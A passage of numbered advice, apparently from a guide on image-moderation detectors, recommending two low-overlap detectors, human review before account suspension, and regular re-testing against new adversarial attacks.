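5. **Choose a second detector for its low overlap with the first.** For the most serious categories, hold the picture if either detector flags it. For milder ones, require both or ask a person, since attackers can also make harmless pictures look forbidden.
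6. **Don't suspend an account on the basis of one automatic verdict.** The user may have shared a picture that someone else altered.
7. **Repeat a fixed set of tests every month and after every known update.** Follow the protocol for authorised testers, and add new attacks as they appear. If a closed service's results change, adjust its threshold, or send more of its verdicts to people until the site has found the cause.
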